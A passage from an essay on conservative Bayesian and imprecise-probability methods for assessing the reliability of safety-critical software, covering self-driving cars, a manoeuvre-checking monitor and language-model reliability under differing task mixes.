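The obvious objection is that the prior confidence itself needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for it. A car may have a simple safety subsystem that stops it when the main software fails, and engineers can verify that subsystem by conventional methods. Simulated driving provides some evidence, as does the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend structured questioning of experts, but acknowledge that this need not produce one correct figure. If several values remain defensible, they advise the assessor to repeat the analysis with each.

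The method's developers themselves doubt such confidence. Strigini observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are very often wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong such analyses can be.

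The effect of an assessor's overconfidence depends on the question. Suppose that one in twenty of the claims experts make with 99% confidence is false, so the assessor of the protection software should have said 95%. Her worst-case probability of failure after 1,000 demands without a failure rises only from 0.000104 to 0.000119. An error in her bound of 0.0001 matters much more. If she should have been 99% sure only that the probability was below 0.001, the worst case after the same tests is just over 0.001. For the car, lowering the confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the test distance required, because the test is too short to outweigh the prior.

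### New cities and new software

Manufacturers constantly update their cars and send them to new places, so the assumption that nothing changes is unlikely to hold for long. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, all the earlier miles count and she can approve the car immediately. If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million more miles in the second city. If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required.

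This follows from what she has left unstated, though it looks absurd given the earlier record and her favourable opinion of the new city. She was 90% sure that the car met its goal in the first city, but has said only that it is probably no worse in the second. Within her 20% of doubt about that, the worst prior makes the car nearly perfect in the first city and just too dangerous in the second. A long clean record in the first city fits that possibility very well, so beyond a certain point, further success there increases the distance she needs in the second. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software. An assessor who has separate grounds for confidence in the new version should state them, because the method cannot use an opinion that she leaves out.

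Zhao and colleagues warn against using disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software, as a substitute for deaths, which are rare. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without an accident. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements may fall partly because supervision has got worse. Even if a downward trend reflects real improvement, the latest update may have made the car more dangerous.

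### A failure that no success can repair

In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad apply the method to one component, a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes to stop it. The monitor can fail by stopping a manoeuvre unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous one. As long as there are no failures, the distinction between these two types does not affect the number of tests.

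Now suppose the monitor intervenes once without need. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain her earlier confidence after a finite number of further successes. If the log also records the kind of failure, her confidence can fall to zero and stay there, because she set a lower limit on the two kinds of failure together but not on each separately. The worst prior can therefore describe a good monitor that never intervenes unnecessarily and a bad one that sometimes does. Under that prior, the recorded failure rules out the good monitor.

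Deleting a column from the log would therefore strengthen the case for the monitor. Salako and Muhammad conclude that assessors who use coarse data can get dangerously optimistic results even when they try to be conservative. They propose a separate lower limit for each kind of failure, with which confidence can recover in both cases.

The zero is not obviously the right answer, and the recovery may not be an illusion. Hardly any engineer believes that a good monitor never gives a false alarm. The zero seems to show that the set of priors contains possibilities the assessor would reject if asked. In the 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad find that a similar zero can arise for any system that has failed once, and call it "misguided" to dismiss the result as too conservative. They say it shows what an unfavourable critic could still claim, given how little the assessor has committed herself to.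 This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a regulator who saw only the zero would not know whether the monitor was bad or the assessor had specified too little of her prior belief.

### Language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use sets of priors differently in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a given mix of tasks. They calculate a range of posterior distributions instead of only the worst one, and let evidence from one kind of programming task affect the estimate for another.

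A model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks, just as a car's depends on the city. If a model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 5% of legal ones, a user with three coding tasks for every legal one will see it fail 2% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix will see it fail 4% of the time. A benchmark score reflects only the mix its designers chose.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the tasks are independent, which they consider reasonable when each one starts in a fresh session. They exclude AI agents that keep a memory or use tools over many steps, because an early mistake can affect every later step. A long series of successful steps by such an agent is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of successes on separate tasks. Neither the formula for miles nor the table of demands applies to these agents without changes.

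### A prior that nobody holds

Bayesians can object that the worst prior is nobody's opinion, since no assessor believes that the software's failure probability is either exactly 0.0001 or exactly 0.0011. Worse, the second point moves as the tests proceed, from 0.091 after ten demands to 0.0011 after 1,000, although a prior should be fixed before the data arrive. This dependence on the data resembles the overfitting that Gong and Meng found in their election poll, where each limit of an interval came from a different distribution.

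Salako and Muhammad accept the description. In the 2025 paper they say that the assessor's real beliefs are the constraints she stated, and in the 2026 paper they add that she need not hold the worst prior. It is enough that somebody with the same evidence could have held it. If the software passes with that prior, it passes with every other prior that fits her statement, including her own. This is a good reason to trust a favourable result, but an unfavourable one is harder to interpret because it may come from a prior she would never have accepted.

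The method is also conservative only about approving an unsafe car, not about delaying a safe one. If a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, about one avoidable death occurs for every 100 million miles that people drive themselves while the tests continue. In the 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad describe their procedure as a special case of Γ-maximin in which the assessor either accepts or rejects the software, and rejection has a fixed value. As in the release decision, that rule's recommendation can reverse once delay has risks.

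### Why both sides can claim the method

A Bayesian can recognise every step. Bishop and colleagues say that the right calculus for an expert's confidence is a "subjective Bayesian one", and they update each prior by Bayes' theorem. The worst case is a probability that some Bayesian could hold, and she can use the calculation to check whether her choice of prior matters.

Followers of Walley have an equally good claim to the conservative method. The priors that match a partial statement form a credal set, and the worst case is an upper expectation over that set. For the protection software after 1,000 demands, the full interval runs from almost 0 to 0.000104. A robust Bayesian analysis would report both ends, but the conservative assessor leaves out the lower end and checks only whether the upper end is acceptable.

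The two readings converge as the assessor answers more questions. If she adds that she is 50% sure the failure probability is below 0.00005, the worst case after 1,000 demands falls from 0.000104 to 0.000078. Salako and Muhammad show in the 2025 paper that as a partial statement approaches a complete prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian result. A Bayesian like O'Hagan would keep asking until there was a single distribution. Bishop and colleagues stop much sooner, because they have found it hard to get even one or two reliable points from an expert.
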